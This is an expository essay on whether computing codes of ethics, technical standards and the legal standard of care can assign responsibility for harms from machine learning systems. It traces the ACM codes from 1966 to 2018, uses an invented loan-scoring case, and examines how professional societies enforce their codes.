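# Professional codes of ethics and standards of care in computing, and whether they can assign responsibility for machine learning systems

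## What a profession, a code of ethics and a standard of care are

A code of ethics is a profession's written statement of how its members ought to act. It binds, at most, the members of the body that issues it. A standard of care is the level of care the law requires, and courts use it to judge conduct that has hurt someone. Computing societies have published codes since the 1960s, and courts have applied standards of care to drivers, doctors and manufacturers for much longer. In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing out its rules. This raises the question of whether a code of ethics or a standard of care can settle who is responsible when such a program does harm.

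Several of the words in that question have a loose everyday meaning and a narrow legal one. "Profession" causes the most trouble.

### Professions

In ordinary speech, a professional is someone who earns a living by a skill, such as a chef or a footballer. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international computing society, uses "computing professional" even more broadly, for anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way, with or without a licence. Lawyers use "professional" much more narrowly. Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software safety, wrote in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, that American courts do not regard athletes or chefs as professionals in the way they regard doctors and lawyers, and that every court that had considered software developers had also excluded them.

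Judges deciding whether an occupation is a profession often work from a list of traits. The best-known version in computing appears in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), in which a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a hospital's claim of "computer malpractice" against its software supplier. The judge took the list from a 1974 ruling by New York's highest court. On that list, a profession requires long formal training and a licence to practise. It has a code of ethics well above the morals of the marketplace and a system for disciplining members who break it. Its members must put social responsibility ahead of pay and behave honourably even when off duty. The judge reasoned that clients trust a professional because of the licence and the code, so the law holds the professional to the standard that led clients to rely on them.

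The licence is probably the most important trait because it gives the others their force. A licensing board can end a career, whereas someone expelled from a society can keep the same job. Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession and bases the proposal on this power. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train to a common standard and prove their competence before admission, and would risk their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care.

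Legal scholars agree on very little about which occupations besides medicine and law count as professions. Scattered court decisions have treated accountants, architects, engineers, social workers and sports coaches as professionals. The American Law Institute, whose "Restatements" summarise case law for judges to follow if they choose, recommended in 1965 that courts include skilled trades such as pilots, electricians and plumbers. In its 2020 volume, it favoured adding insurance agents but not construction contractors. Choi traces the trait list to early twentieth-century sociologists who wanted to know what set the "gentlemanly" occupations apart, and he cites later critics who thought the exercise arbitrary. The criticism has some weight, because scholars who drew up the list by looking at doctors, lawyers and clergymen were likely to choose traits that those occupations share.

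### Codes, technical standards, statutes and contracts

A duty to test a system before release could appear in a code of ethics, a technical standard, a statute or a contract. Even with identical wording, its force would be quite different in each.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | A professional society | At most, the society's members | Discipline by the society, up to expulsion |
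| Technical standard | A standards body or public agency, usually with firms and outside experts | Nobody, by its own force | Usually nothing, by its own force |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms | A fine, a prosecution or a lawsuit, depending on the statute |
| Contract | The parties to it | Those same parties | A claim by the other side, usually for money |

Of these, the technical standard is the least familiar to most people. It is an agreed written way of doing something, such as measuring the strength of a cable or documenting a dataset. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains that, under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, compliance with a "standard" is voluntary and compliance with a "technical regulation" is compulsory. The leading American example for AI is the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National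 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST developed it over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organisations and is now revising it. The framework is voluntary, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Private bodies write many other standards. In 2025 NIST began preparing early drafts on AI topics, including testing, to hand over to the private-sector standards process.

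Each of the four kinds of rule can also incorporate or rely on another. Two firms can make a voluntary standard binding on each other by writing it into their contract. A legislature can write the standard into a statute, or create a safe harbour, which legally protects a party that followed a named standard or procedure. Lawyers can cite a code or standard in court as evidence of what careful people do, even where it binds nobody.

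In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that sets out how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they think contracts will generally allocate liability among the firms that supply and use an AI system. But a contract does little for a pedestrian or a job applicant who never signed one. Without a contract, an injured person's main route is a claim in negligence.

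### Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence is the part of the law that deals with careless harm, including harm between strangers. According to CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in an American casebook, judges in Wisconsin tell jurors that "a person is negligent when he fails to exercise ordinary care." A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, usually by showing that each is more likely true than not.

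LibreTexts' *Negligence*, from a business-law textbook, illustrates them with two road accidents. David's car veers and hits Sarah, who is crossing the road lawfully, severely injuring her. Kevin then fails to stop at a junction and hits the ambulance taking her to hospital, because his brakes are faulty and for years he has not had the money to repair them. Sarah dies of her injuries from the second crash.

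Suppose her family sues both men. Duty is the easy part to establish, because modern American courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for other people, and drivers plainly owe it to everyone on the road.

Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of care. The ordinary standard is reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably careful party would have done. A jury decides this in most American trials, and a judge in most English ones. The test is objective, so what Kevin was thinking does not matter, and his lack of money is unlikely to help him much. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example that courts hold newly licensed teenagers and professional racing drivers to the same standard on the road. The CALI casebook advises students to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken and did not, and then to ask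 whether it would have cost too much for the risk it removed. For Kevin, the precaution is a brake repair. Where a legislature has already settled what careful people must do, as with traffic laws, an American court may accept the violation as proof of carelessness, which lawyers call "negligence per se".

To prove causation, the family must first show that Sarah would have lived but for the defendant's carelessness. This is true of both men, because she would not have been in the ambulance without David's lapse and would have reached the hospital without Kevin's neglect. The family must also show that the link between the carelessness and the death is not too remote, which American lawyers call proximate cause. David's lawyer would argue that Kevin's bad brakes were a separate event that nobody at the first accident could have foreseen. The family's lawyer would reply that a further crash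 is an ordinary hazard of an emergency drive to hospital. Choi expects AI developers to argue, like David, that they could not have foreseen what later users would do with their models.

Finally, damage means a real injury, typically bodily harm or damage to property. American courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, such as lost profits, reasoning that the parties should have dealt with the matter by contract.

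Malpractice is negligence by a member of a legally recognised profession. It has the same four elements as ordinary negligence, but breach is measured against customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession usually do, rather than what a reasonable person would have done. Choi's Communications of the ACM column illustrates the difference with a home inspector, whom the law treats as an ordinary defendant. An inspector who followed the industry's whole checklist can still lose if the jury decides that the checklist was poor, whereas a doctor who followed accepted practice has traditionally been protected from that kind of judgment. That protection has weakened. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a restatement of medical malpractice law, approved by the American Law Institute's members in 2024, under which juries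 may sometimes override custom that falls short of contemporary standards. Professional status can also hurt the defendant, because the bar on purely financial claims does not apply in malpractice cases.

English lawyers more often speak of professional negligence. According to Whittaker, professionals in England have a duty to use reasonable skill and care, and courts judge whether they have done so by what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, with help from expert witnesses and guidance from professional bodies.

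### Responsibility and liability

Responsibility here means being the party who should answer for an outcome, morally or by role. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise put it right. The same person often has both, so people use the words interchangeably, but either can exist without the other.

Choi's article gives two examples of conduct that a person should answer for but that brings no liability in negligence. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic fine, but no one can sue her for negligence, because no one was injured. Some courts hold that a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, so a man who watches a child drown in shallow water may owe the parents nothing in law, though few people would say that he has nothing to answer for. Liability without personal fault is also common. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an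 employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did everything properly.

Only a human being or an organisation can be liable for harm caused by an AI system. According to the law firm Freshfields, the reasoning in the English statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot be liable. Vicarious liability does not solve this, because it requires a person who committed the original wrong. Whittaker notes that an employer can be vicariously liable when an employee misuses an AI tool, but that no one can be vicariously liable for the tool itself.

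### Machine learning systems

A program that decides loan applications can be written by hand or built by machine learning. A programmer who writes it by hand chooses every rule, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and a colleague can read the rules and object to one. Engineers who use machine learning start from records of past loans. They choose a general form for the program, with many adjustable settings, and run a procedure that changes the settings until the program's outputs closely match the records. They pick the data, the form and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rule that turns a particular applicant down. The party that builds or trains the system is its developer, and the party that uses it on people is its deployer. These are often different companies, and the records may come from still others.

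This way of building software makes it hard to say what the program was supposed to do. A specification describes a task precisely enough for someone to check the result against it. *Specifications* (2024) divides it into a statement of the task and a way of verifying the output, and shows that a clearly stated task can still lack a way to verify the output. Its example is the question "What is the longest river in the world?", which is clear, but a person who needs to ask it has no way to tell that "Mississippi" is wrong.

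Engineers can write down the target for some learned systems. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) mentions chess programs, and controllers that turn a measured distance into a speed command, whose output an engineer can compare with a formula. No one has a complete formula for a system that answers medical questions or spots pedestrians. According to NIST, AI differs from traditional software partly because the correct answers may not exist or may be unavailable, and because developers have difficulty deciding what to test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers machines such as vehicles and robots that act through learned components, still treats the shortage of specifications as a bottleneck for every kind of safety check. Ordinary software often ships without a complete specification too, so the difference is one of degree,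 but in learned systems the missing part is usually the central behaviour.

In practice, developers test machine learning systems on samples and report error rates, which affects what a court can ask. When brakes fail, they have clearly malfunctioned. But a pedestrian detector that misses one person in ten thousand may be performing exactly as its tests predicted when it misses someone. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) suggests that the lack of specifications may even explain why people speak of "hallucinations" in text generators rather than bugs. If it is unclear whether a system malfunctioned, the inquiry has to turn to who chose the data, who decided that one miss in ten thousand was good enough, and who put the detector on a public road.

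### A test for assigning responsibility

Codes, standards, statutes, contracts and the rules of negligence might each assign responsibility, but each does so only if it identifies a party, makes clear that party's duty, and attaches a consequence to failing to meet it.

Negligence law assigns responsibility in the case of Kevin because it identifies the driver, holds him to reasonable care and makes him pay damages. A company policy promising that "humans remain accountable" for its AI does not, because an injured person cannot tell from it which humans are accountable. NIST's framework comes closer, since it describes the tasks of data scientists, system operators, auditors and senior managers in some detail, but it is voluntary and sets no penalty for a manager who skips a task. A code of ethics can assign responsibility to members of the society that adopts it, but not to coworkers who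 are not members.

A device can pass the test and still be unfair. A statute that makes manufacturers pay for every defect, however careful they were, passes easily, but some people would call it unjust. The test also allows more than one person to be responsible. A court might hold both drivers responsible for Sarah's death, and would then have to decide each driver's share.

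## What the computing codes say

The ACM has adopted four statements of conduct, which its archive lists as guidelines from 1966 and codes from 1972, 1992 and 2018. The latest is the *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018). Many computing professionals also belong to the IEEE, an international society of electrical, electronic and computer engineers, or BCS, the chartered institute for IT in Britain, both of which have their own codes. Under all of these documents, members should be honest, work within their competence and look after the public. The documents differ in how closely they tie a particular person to a particular outcome, and the ACM's wording on this has loosened over the years.

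### The ACM codes from 1966 to 1992

The ACM's Council adopted its Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing on 11 November 1966. The Code of Professional Conduct that followed in 1972 was more like a lawyer's code, with broad canons, "ethical considerations" that described good conduct under each canon, and disciplinary rules for the society to enforce. *Codes of Ethics*, an appendix to a computing textbook, summarises the five canons, which required members to act with integrity, raise the competence and prestige of the profession, accept responsibility for their own work, act with professional responsibility, and use their special knowledge for human welfare. Under the canon on responsibility, members could accept only assignments they could reasonably expect to complete to specification. One of the disciplinary rules forbade members to limit their liability to clients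 for their own malpractice.

*Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, by Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, explains why societies had written codes in this way. A profession that wanted to regulate itself had to convince the public that it could deter misconduct, and a code backed by a review board seemed to be the means. The paper presents the replacement code, adopted by the ACM on 16 October 1992, which consisted of 24 imperatives phrased as personal promises that began "As an ACM member I will".

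The 1992 code replaced rules that depended on particular technologies, which might go out of date, with broad ethical aspirations. According to *Making a Positive Impact*, an article by the people who later revised the code, the ACM also began to treat the code less as a way to monitor members and more as a way to educate them. These changes probably helped the code last 26 years, but they left less to enforce. A committee can establish whether a member tried to escape liability for malpractice, but it would have more trouble establishing that a member had failed to contribute to human well-being.

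### The Software Engineering Code

The IEEE Computer Society set up a committee in May 1993 to explore establishing software engineering as a profession. By January 1994 it was working jointly with the ACM. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson report in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* that the joint committee wanted standards on which "industrial decisions, professional certification, and educational curricula" could rest. A code of ethics was therefore part of a larger plan to give software engineers the traits of a profession.

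People usually date ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* to 1999, when the IEEE Computer Society published it, but Gotterbarn and Miller state in *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum* that both societies approved it in 1998. The code has a short version and a full one, organised under eight principles: public, client and employer, product, judgment, management, profession, colleagues and self.

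This code assigns responsibility more directly than any of the ACM's general codes. Its first clause under "public" instructs engineers to accept full responsibility for their own work. Clause 1.03 allows an engineer to approve software for release only with a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications, passes appropriate tests, and does not reduce quality of life or privacy or harm the environment. The clause therefore applies to a specific person, the engineer who approves the software, and lists what that person must check.

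Machine learning makes the list harder to apply. An engineer can run appropriate tests on a pedestrian detector but cannot confirm that it meets its specification, because the specification is incomplete. A strict reading of the clause would forbid the release of most learned systems. Engineers could read it more loosely and treat a target error rate as the specification, but the important decision would then be who sets the target, which the clause does not cover.

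### The IEEE and BCS codes

The IEEE's code now makes a stronger commitment to the public but is less explicit about responsibility. Under an early version, members had to accept responsibility for their actions. *Codes of Ethics* (2001), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces a later version whose first promise was to accept responsibility for making engineering decisions consistent with public safety, health and welfare. By 2018, as Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reported, members promised to "hold paramount" those same interests. The opening promise no longer mentions accepting responsibility. Under the current code, members are also expected to help society understand new technologies, including "intelligent systems".

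The BCS Code of Conduct groups its duties under the public interest, competence and integrity, duty to the "relevant authority" (normally an employer or client), and duty to the profession. It goes further than the American codes in one respect, because members accept professional responsibility for the work of colleagues under their supervision as well as their own. This suggests that the leader of a team building a model is responsible for the team's work, if the leader is a BCS member.

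| Code | Form | Wording on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, 1972 | Five canons, with ideals and disciplinary rules | Members accept responsibility for their own work |
| ACM, 1992 | 24 first-person imperatives | A member who misrepresents a system answers for the resulting harm |
| Software Engineering Code, 1999 | Eight principles with numbered clauses | Engineers accept full responsibility for their own work, and approve only software they have good grounds to think safe |
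| IEEE, current | Ten commitments | Members put public safety, health and welfare first |
| BCS, current | Four groups of duties | Members accept responsibility for their own work and for the work of those they supervise |
| ACM, 2018 | 25 principles with guidelines | "Those responsible" for unintended harm undo or reduce it as far as possible |

### "Must" and "should" in the 2018 Code

An ACM task force published three drafts of the Code for comment, starting in December 2016, and the Council adopted the final text on 22 June 2018. The Code is addressed to all computing professionals, including students, but only ACM members commit to it. ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries at the time, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*.

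Some commenters disliked how rarely the draft Code used "must". The task force responded in *ACM Code of Ethics*, an article published with the third draft in early 2018. That draft used "must" three times and "should" 76 times. The drafters preferred "should" partly because they saw the Code as a set of aspirations, and partly because its principles can conflict. If a professional "must" follow two principles and cannot follow both, she breaks the Code whatever she does, even if her choice is ethically justified. With "should", she can put one principle ahead of the other and explain her reasoning.

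The argument from conflict is weaker than it looks, because a "must" can include an exception. Under the Code, for example, professionals must obey laws and their organisation's rules unless they have a compelling ethical justification for doing otherwise. The drafters could have written other duties the same way.

The adopted ACM Code uses "must" five times. It dropped the most sweeping "must" in the third draft, which said that professionals "must always support the public good". The five cover obeying rules, accepting responsibility for breaking one, reporting major risks, telling an employer or client about missing expertise, and taking precautions when using unauthorised access to disrupt a malicious system. An outsider can check whether someone met most of these requirements, so they probably make the Code easier to apply.

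Other edits made it harder to say who answers for harm. The first draft, which the task force based on the 1992 text, held the individual professional accountable for any harm that came from misrepresenting a system's features. The second draft had a similar line about dishonest professionals and also included an obligation "to accept personal accountability for professional work". ACM's side-by-side comparison of the second and third drafts shows that the task force cut both lines, and the adopted Code has nothing as direct. Its guideline on harm tells "those responsible" to undo or reduce unintended harm, without specifying who they are.

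A late change to the principles for leaders brought the Code closer to the law of negligence. The third draft condemned processes that "deliberately or inadvertently" violate the Code's principles, and the adopted text replaced "inadvertently" with "negligently". A mistake in designing a process is therefore a breach only if it was careless.

### The clauses that bear on machine learning

The task force did not at first want to name machine learning. Commenters asked for principles on artificial intelligence, and the drafters replied that such principles followed from the general ones and that the Code should outlast particular technologies. The third draft referred only to "self-changing systems", but the adopted version of the passage, in principle 2.5, refers to "machine learning systems". This change widened the passage's reach considerably, because many learned systems stop changing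 when training ends, such as a detector whose settings the developer freezes before sale.

The guideline for Principle 2.5, on evaluating computer systems and their impacts, calls for "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate the risks of machine learning systems. If no one can reliably predict a system's future risks, the system needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Anything that might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties", where the third draft had "should".

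The ACM does not define "extraordinary care". The phrase ordinarily means more than reasonable care, but the guideline gives no example of what more is required. The rule about unpredictable risks is more useful because it sets a default. A team that cannot predict the risks and will not keep reassessing them must not deploy the system.

Under Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", a computing professional has an obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm, and if leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". An earlier draft limited this duty to serious harm that a professional came across at work. The final version widened the duty but balanced it with a warning that careless reports can themselves do harm, so a professional should assess the situation first. Under the same principle, professionals should follow generally accepted best practices unless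 they have a compelling ethical reason not to. This resembles customary care in malpractice law, but machine learning is a young field and may not have much settled practice to follow.

The Code gives heavier duties to leaders, whom it defines broadly as anyone in an organisation or group with influence, educational responsibilities or managerial responsibilities. A senior engineer without a management title could therefore qualify. Leaders should set clear policies consistent with the Code, reward people who comply, and act when someone does not. When a system becomes part of the infrastructure of society, as a scoring model might if most lenders in a country used it, leaders should also see that people have fair access, and computing professionals should monitor how much society depends on the system. Where appropriate standards of care do not exist, professionals "have a duty to ensure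 they are developed". The second draft said only that there might be such a duty. Here "standards of care" means good practice in general and has no legal force.

### A loan-scoring model retrained every month

An invented case helps show how much of this amounts to an instruction. A software company trains a model to score loan applications and sells it to a bank that receives 4,000 applications a month. On the first of each month, a program retrains the model on the bank's latest repayment records and puts the new version into service without anyone looking at it. The model refuses 30% of applicants under 25 in February and 45% in March. Its overall error rate hardly changes, because young applicants are a small share of all applicants.

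Principle 2.5 applies. The developers could not have predicted how the March version would treat people, because the records that shaped it did not exist when they tested the product. Someone therefore has to keep reassessing the risks after the sale, or the bank should stop using the model. An engineer at either company who notices the jump in refusals and thinks it might lead to major risk must report it. Under principle 1.4, on fairness, the refused applicants should also have some way to seek redress.

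The Code does not specify who must do the reassessment, because its sentences about extraordinary care and reassessment have no person as their subject. The principle as a whole is addressed to "a computing professional", and several people in the story fit that description: the engineer who wrote the retraining program, the data scientist who chose the measure of error, the analyst at the bank who watches the scores, and the manager who bought the system. Each could honestly believe that one of the others was doing it. The approval clause in the Software Engineering Code helps only a little, since the last thing a person approved may have been the retraining program, months before the March version existed.

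The Code also does not define "frequent". It might mean at every retraining, but a bank used to annual audits could consider a quarterly check frequent. If the model went wrong just after one check, it could process up to 12,000 applications before the next.

The threshold is the most difficult question. In March, an analyst would see nothing wrong in the overall error rate but would be alarmed by a comparison of refusals by age. The ACM leaves the choice of measure to professional judgment and does not define "major risk". There may also be a problem that no threshold would catch. *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing*, a recent column in Communications of the ACM, warns that discussion of AI ethics deals mostly with harm, which can reduce ethics to risk management. Whether a bank should judge a 22-year-old by how other young borrowers behaved is an ethical question even if the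 model's risks are well controlled.

The bank could fill most of these gaps itself with a policy that names one analyst, requires a check before each new version goes live, and suspends the model if refusals for any age group rise by more than five percentage points. Under the Code, leaders should adopt policies that reflect its principles, which gives the bank's managers a reason to write such a policy. But the bank's policy, rather than the Code, would then be assigning responsibility, and a bank that wrote a vaguer one could still say that it had followed the Code.

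### The 2022 statement on algorithmic systems

Outside the Code, the ACM has been clearer about the responsibility of organisations. In October 2022 its Technology Policy Council published a *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*. Under its nine principles, the operators of a system should be responsible for their decisions whether or not they use algorithms to make them. They should also answer for the whole system as they deploy it, not just its parts, even when no one can explain in detail how the algorithm reached a result.

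In the loan case, this makes the bank responsible for the March refusals. It cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming the model or pointing out that another company built it. The statement identifies a responsible party better than the Code does, largely because it is addressed to institutions. A refused applicant will know the bank's name, but probably not the name of anyone who worked on the model.

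The statement still leaves out the individuals inside the bank and does not divide responsibility between the bank and the software company. It also has less force than the Code. The ACM can discipline a member who violates the Code, but banks are not members and face no penalty for ignoring the statement.

### Two criticisms and the drafters' reply

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI ethics had borrowed its method from medicine without the conditions that make it work there. He named four differences. Doctors share the aim of protecting patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first, while developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect. Medicine has a long history of debate about what a good doctor does, while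 AI developers come from many disciplines without a shared tradition. Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees. Doctors who behave badly can face a licensing board or a malpractice claim, but AI development has no comparable system of accountability.

The drafters usually answer complaints about vagueness by saying that the Code was never meant to produce verdicts. When the ACM (2018) announced the new text, Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision, said that it was a basis for making ethical decisions and had not been designed "as an algorithm for solving ethical problems". The task force had also turned down requests to define "harm" and "public good", reasoning that social values change and that working out what such words mean in a given case is part of a professional's skill.

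This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a rulebook, and medical codes are not algorithms either. But it does not really answer Mittelstadt, who argues that medicine surrounds its general principles with institutions that make them specific. The ACM's own teaching material tends to support him. In one of the invented cases published with the Code, a medical researcher named Quinn wants to release the source code of a tool that links anonymised genetic, clinical and social media records. The ACM recommends consulting the research team's ethics review board. Quinn has such a board because the project is medical research, but the engineers behind the loan model would probably have nothing like it to consult.

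For *Whose Side Are Ethics Codes On?* (2020), Anne Washington and Rachel Kuo analysed the language of data ethics codes from corporations and professional associations, and interviewed community organisers about how technology affected the people they worked with. The codes tended to treat consumers as if they were the whole of society, and contained little about the power of affected people to act for themselves. They concluded that a code that elevates consumers may push the needs of more vulnerable people below theirs. In the loan case, such a code would protect the bank as a customer and borrowers as users, but would do less for someone who stopped applying because everyone on her street had been refused.

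The 2018 Code is a partial exception, at least on paper. Its first principle says that all people are stakeholders in computing and that professionals should give more attention and priority to the less advantaged when interests conflict. The task force explained that by "the public" it meant everyone affected. The criticism about power is harder to meet. The drafters invited outsiders to comment on the text, but someone whom a system has harmed does not help decide what the Code requires in her case. A professional decides that, usually while working for the company that built or bought the system. Calling the Code a basis for decision-making does not answer this criticism, which is about who makes the decisions.

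### Recent amendments

The ACM does not appear to have begun another revision of its code. Its archive marks the 2018 text as current, and its Committee on Professional Ethics, whose tasks include recommending updates, does not list a revision among its recent activities. The committee does list a 2024 conference presentation called "Closing the AI responsibility gap with the code of ethics". The "responsibility gap" is the claim that a learning system can cause harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

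Other professions have moved sooner to revise their codes. In April 2026 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), whose members run surveys and polls, proposed changes to its code and put them to a membership vote. The changes, which AAPOR (2026) attributes partly to the growing use of AI, include new requirements on disclosure and responsibility. The association also proposed to stop reviewing its code on a fixed five-year cycle.

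In the same month, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), a British-based professional body, published a new Code of Professional Conduct that covers AI and other disruptive technologies. According to the ICE (2026), it gives specific guidance on how members should maintain integrity and accountability when they use such tools. Paula McMahon, who chairs the institution's ethics committee, said the real test would be how the wider membership received, used and interpreted the document. The guidance is for engineers who use AI in their own work. Most of the people who build the tools are not civil engineers, so the code does not bind them.

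## How codes are enforced, by societies and by licensing

A code of ethics has little force unless someone can penalise a member who breaks it. A computing society can take away membership and the privileges that go with it. A state can require a licence to do the work, and can revoke that licence. American states have tried licensing software work on a small scale, with little success, and neither the United States nor Britain requires a general licence to build machine learning systems. A law professor and Britain's main computing society now want to change that.

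### An ACM complaint, step by step

The ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics handles complaints under the Code. The procedure in force in August 2022 covers only members of the society and of its special interest groups. The committee finished revising the procedure in March 2024, according to the ACM's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for 2023–24, so some details may now differ.

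A complainant fills in a form that identifies the provisions of the Code a member allegedly broke and describes the facts. The form should normally arrive within 180 days of the violation, but the committee's chair may accept a late one. The chair can also open a case without a complaint. The procedure refers to violations by "other Members", so it is unclear whether a non-member can file.

The chair then decides whether to take the case. The chair usually rejects a complaint if it contains too few facts to investigate or if there is good reason to think the complainant acted in bad faith. The chair and the ACM's chief executive can also decline any complaint at their discretion, for example when another organisation has a greater interest in the dispute or when the conduct is already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. They can instead put the complaint on hold until the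 other proceedings end.

If the case goes ahead, ACM staff or committee members hold a preliminary inquiry, which they try to finish within six months. They interview the parties, read any documents the parties supply, and may consult experts, who must be ACM members. The chair then decides whether the member broke the Code and recommends a penalty. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include temporary suspension of membership and bans from ACM conferences, publications or volunteer posts. At any stage the chair may offer to settle the case by agreement, in which case the public will probably never hear of it.

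A member who rejects the chair's recommendation gets a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body. The Council meets in private, hears witnesses from both sides, and votes by secret ballot. It has to find that the violation more likely than not occurred, and that the violation showed a lack of integrity or gave other reasonable cause for action. Each finding needs the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, so an absence counts as a vote against. On a council of 16, for example, five absences or objections would end the case. The chair can instead offer a hearing before a panel of three randomly selected Council members, where two votes are enough.

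Under the ACM's 2022 procedure, the president alone decided appeals. An Appeals Committee now decides them. A sanctioned member has 30 days to appeal and must present new material, or information that might lead to a different decision.

The ACM's enforcement procedure includes notice to the accused, a standard of proof and an appeal. Most of it protects the accused member, which makes sense when a finding could damage a career. The ACM keeps the proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can. It may tell its members that the Council has sanctioned someone, but participants must otherwise keep the case confidential and delete their case documents when it closes. A complainant who talks about the case may violate the Code.

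### The number of complaints

In early 2023, an article in Communications of the ACM gave typical yearly figures for the three sets of rules that the ACM enforces against individuals.

| Rules | Complaints a year | Within scope and with enough evidence to pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Ethics | 5 to 10 | 2 to 5 |
| Policy against harassment at ACM events | 10 to 15 | 5 to 10 |
| Publication rules, such as those on plagiarism | About 100 | About 35 |

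The ACM has nearly 100,000 members and each year receives at most about one complaint under the Code per 10,000 members. The figures do not separate complaints about computing systems from those about other matters, such as disputes between colleagues. Because the proceedings are confidential, an outsider cannot tell whether the ACM has ever disciplined anyone for building something harmful.

More recent counts are available only for the publication rules. The ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 66 the year before and the most in any year since 2017. Of these 82, 62 concerned authorship, a category that includes plagiarism. The earlier estimate of about 100 may have counted complaints differently. Of the 376 complaints since 2017, investigators had resolved 183 and found a violation in 115.

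One of the publication cases involved AI. Several undergraduates and a professor submitted a conference paper with false citations. The students admitted using generative tools to make the reference list and not checking it, and the professor admitted failing to oversee their work. The conference rejected the paper, and the ACM barred the professor from contributing to any of its venues for a year.

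This case easily passes the test for assigning responsibility. The rules identified the authors, authors have a duty to check their references, and the professor lost something of value. The ACM could do this because it runs the conference and publishes the papers, so it had the evidence and controlled what the professor wanted. It has no such control over a bank's loan model. Even within publishing, it will not investigate misconduct in work it did not publish, and five of the 2025 complaints were about such work.

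Sanctions also work better inside the ACM than outside it. SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, has described the database that the ACM uses to enforce them. Conference chairs and journal editors check names against it before appointing people. If there is a match, they learn that the person is ineligible, but not why or for how long. Employers do not have access. An academic who needs to publish at ACM conferences could therefore lose much more than an engineer at a software company, who might not notice the sanction.

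The ACM has considered telling more people about violations. Under the draft policy described in the Communications of the ACM article, it could inform a violator's employer in the more serious cases. A law firm that reviewed the draft warned of a significant risk of a defamation claim. The ethics committee's consultation on the policy ended in March 2024, according to its annual report.

### A complaint about a harmful model

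The loan-scoring model discussed earlier began refusing 45% of applicants under 25 in March. Suppose a 23-year-old it refused wants to complain to the ACM.

She would first have to find out which engineers built the model and whether any of them belongs to the ACM. If none does, the procedure does not apply. If one does, she may already be too late, because an engineer who finished the retraining program in July did so more than 180 days before the March refusals. The chair could accept the complaint anyway, or treat the failure to reassess the model as a more recent violation, but either would be at the chair's discretion.

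If she also sues the bank or complains to a regulator, the ACM may decline or postpone her complaint. This is reasonable, since a court, unlike the ACM, can compel the bank to produce its records. But it makes the ACM more likely to leave a matter to a court or regulator when the harm is more serious.

The Code does not specify whether the engineer or the bank should have reassessed the model after the sale, so an inquiry would then have to decide. The committee would have to judge industrial practice without much industrial experience, since by its own account four of its 21 members worked in industry on 30 June 2024. Even if the Council expelled the engineer, the model would keep refusing young applicants. The 23-year-old would get no compensation, because the ACM only enforces its own policies.

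An engineer inside the company would be better placed to complain, since she would know who did what. The ACM treats retaliation against a good-faith complainant as a breach of the Code, which protects her from other ACM members. But if her manager never joined the society, the ACM cannot discipline the manager for dismissing her.

The ACM seems to know that membership is the main limit on enforcing its Code. The committee's annual report lists $5,000 spent on a project to explore applying the Code to non-members, but it does not explain how this would work. The ACM would have few sanctions against them. It can ban non-members from its events, as it already does for harassment, but it cannot expel them.

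### The British and Australian societies

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) is clearer than the ACM about who may complain. According to its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*, anyone can complain about a member by submitting a form with evidence. If the complaint is substantiated, a Disciplinary Committee takes it up and can impose sanctions, which the member can appeal in some circumstances. A refused borrower in Australia would therefore know that she could complain, but only about an ACS member.

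The British society, BCS, expects its rules to be stricter than the general law, and BCS (2022) states that it will enforce them through disciplinary action, up to expulsion. It can take more away from members than the ACM can, because it awards chartered status, a title for members whose competence it has assessed. As a licensed member of the Engineering Council, it can also award the title of Chartered Engineer. In 2024 it set up a working group to compare its code and disciplinary rules with those of other bodies, including the Engineering Council's ethical principles (terms of reference, BCS, 2024).

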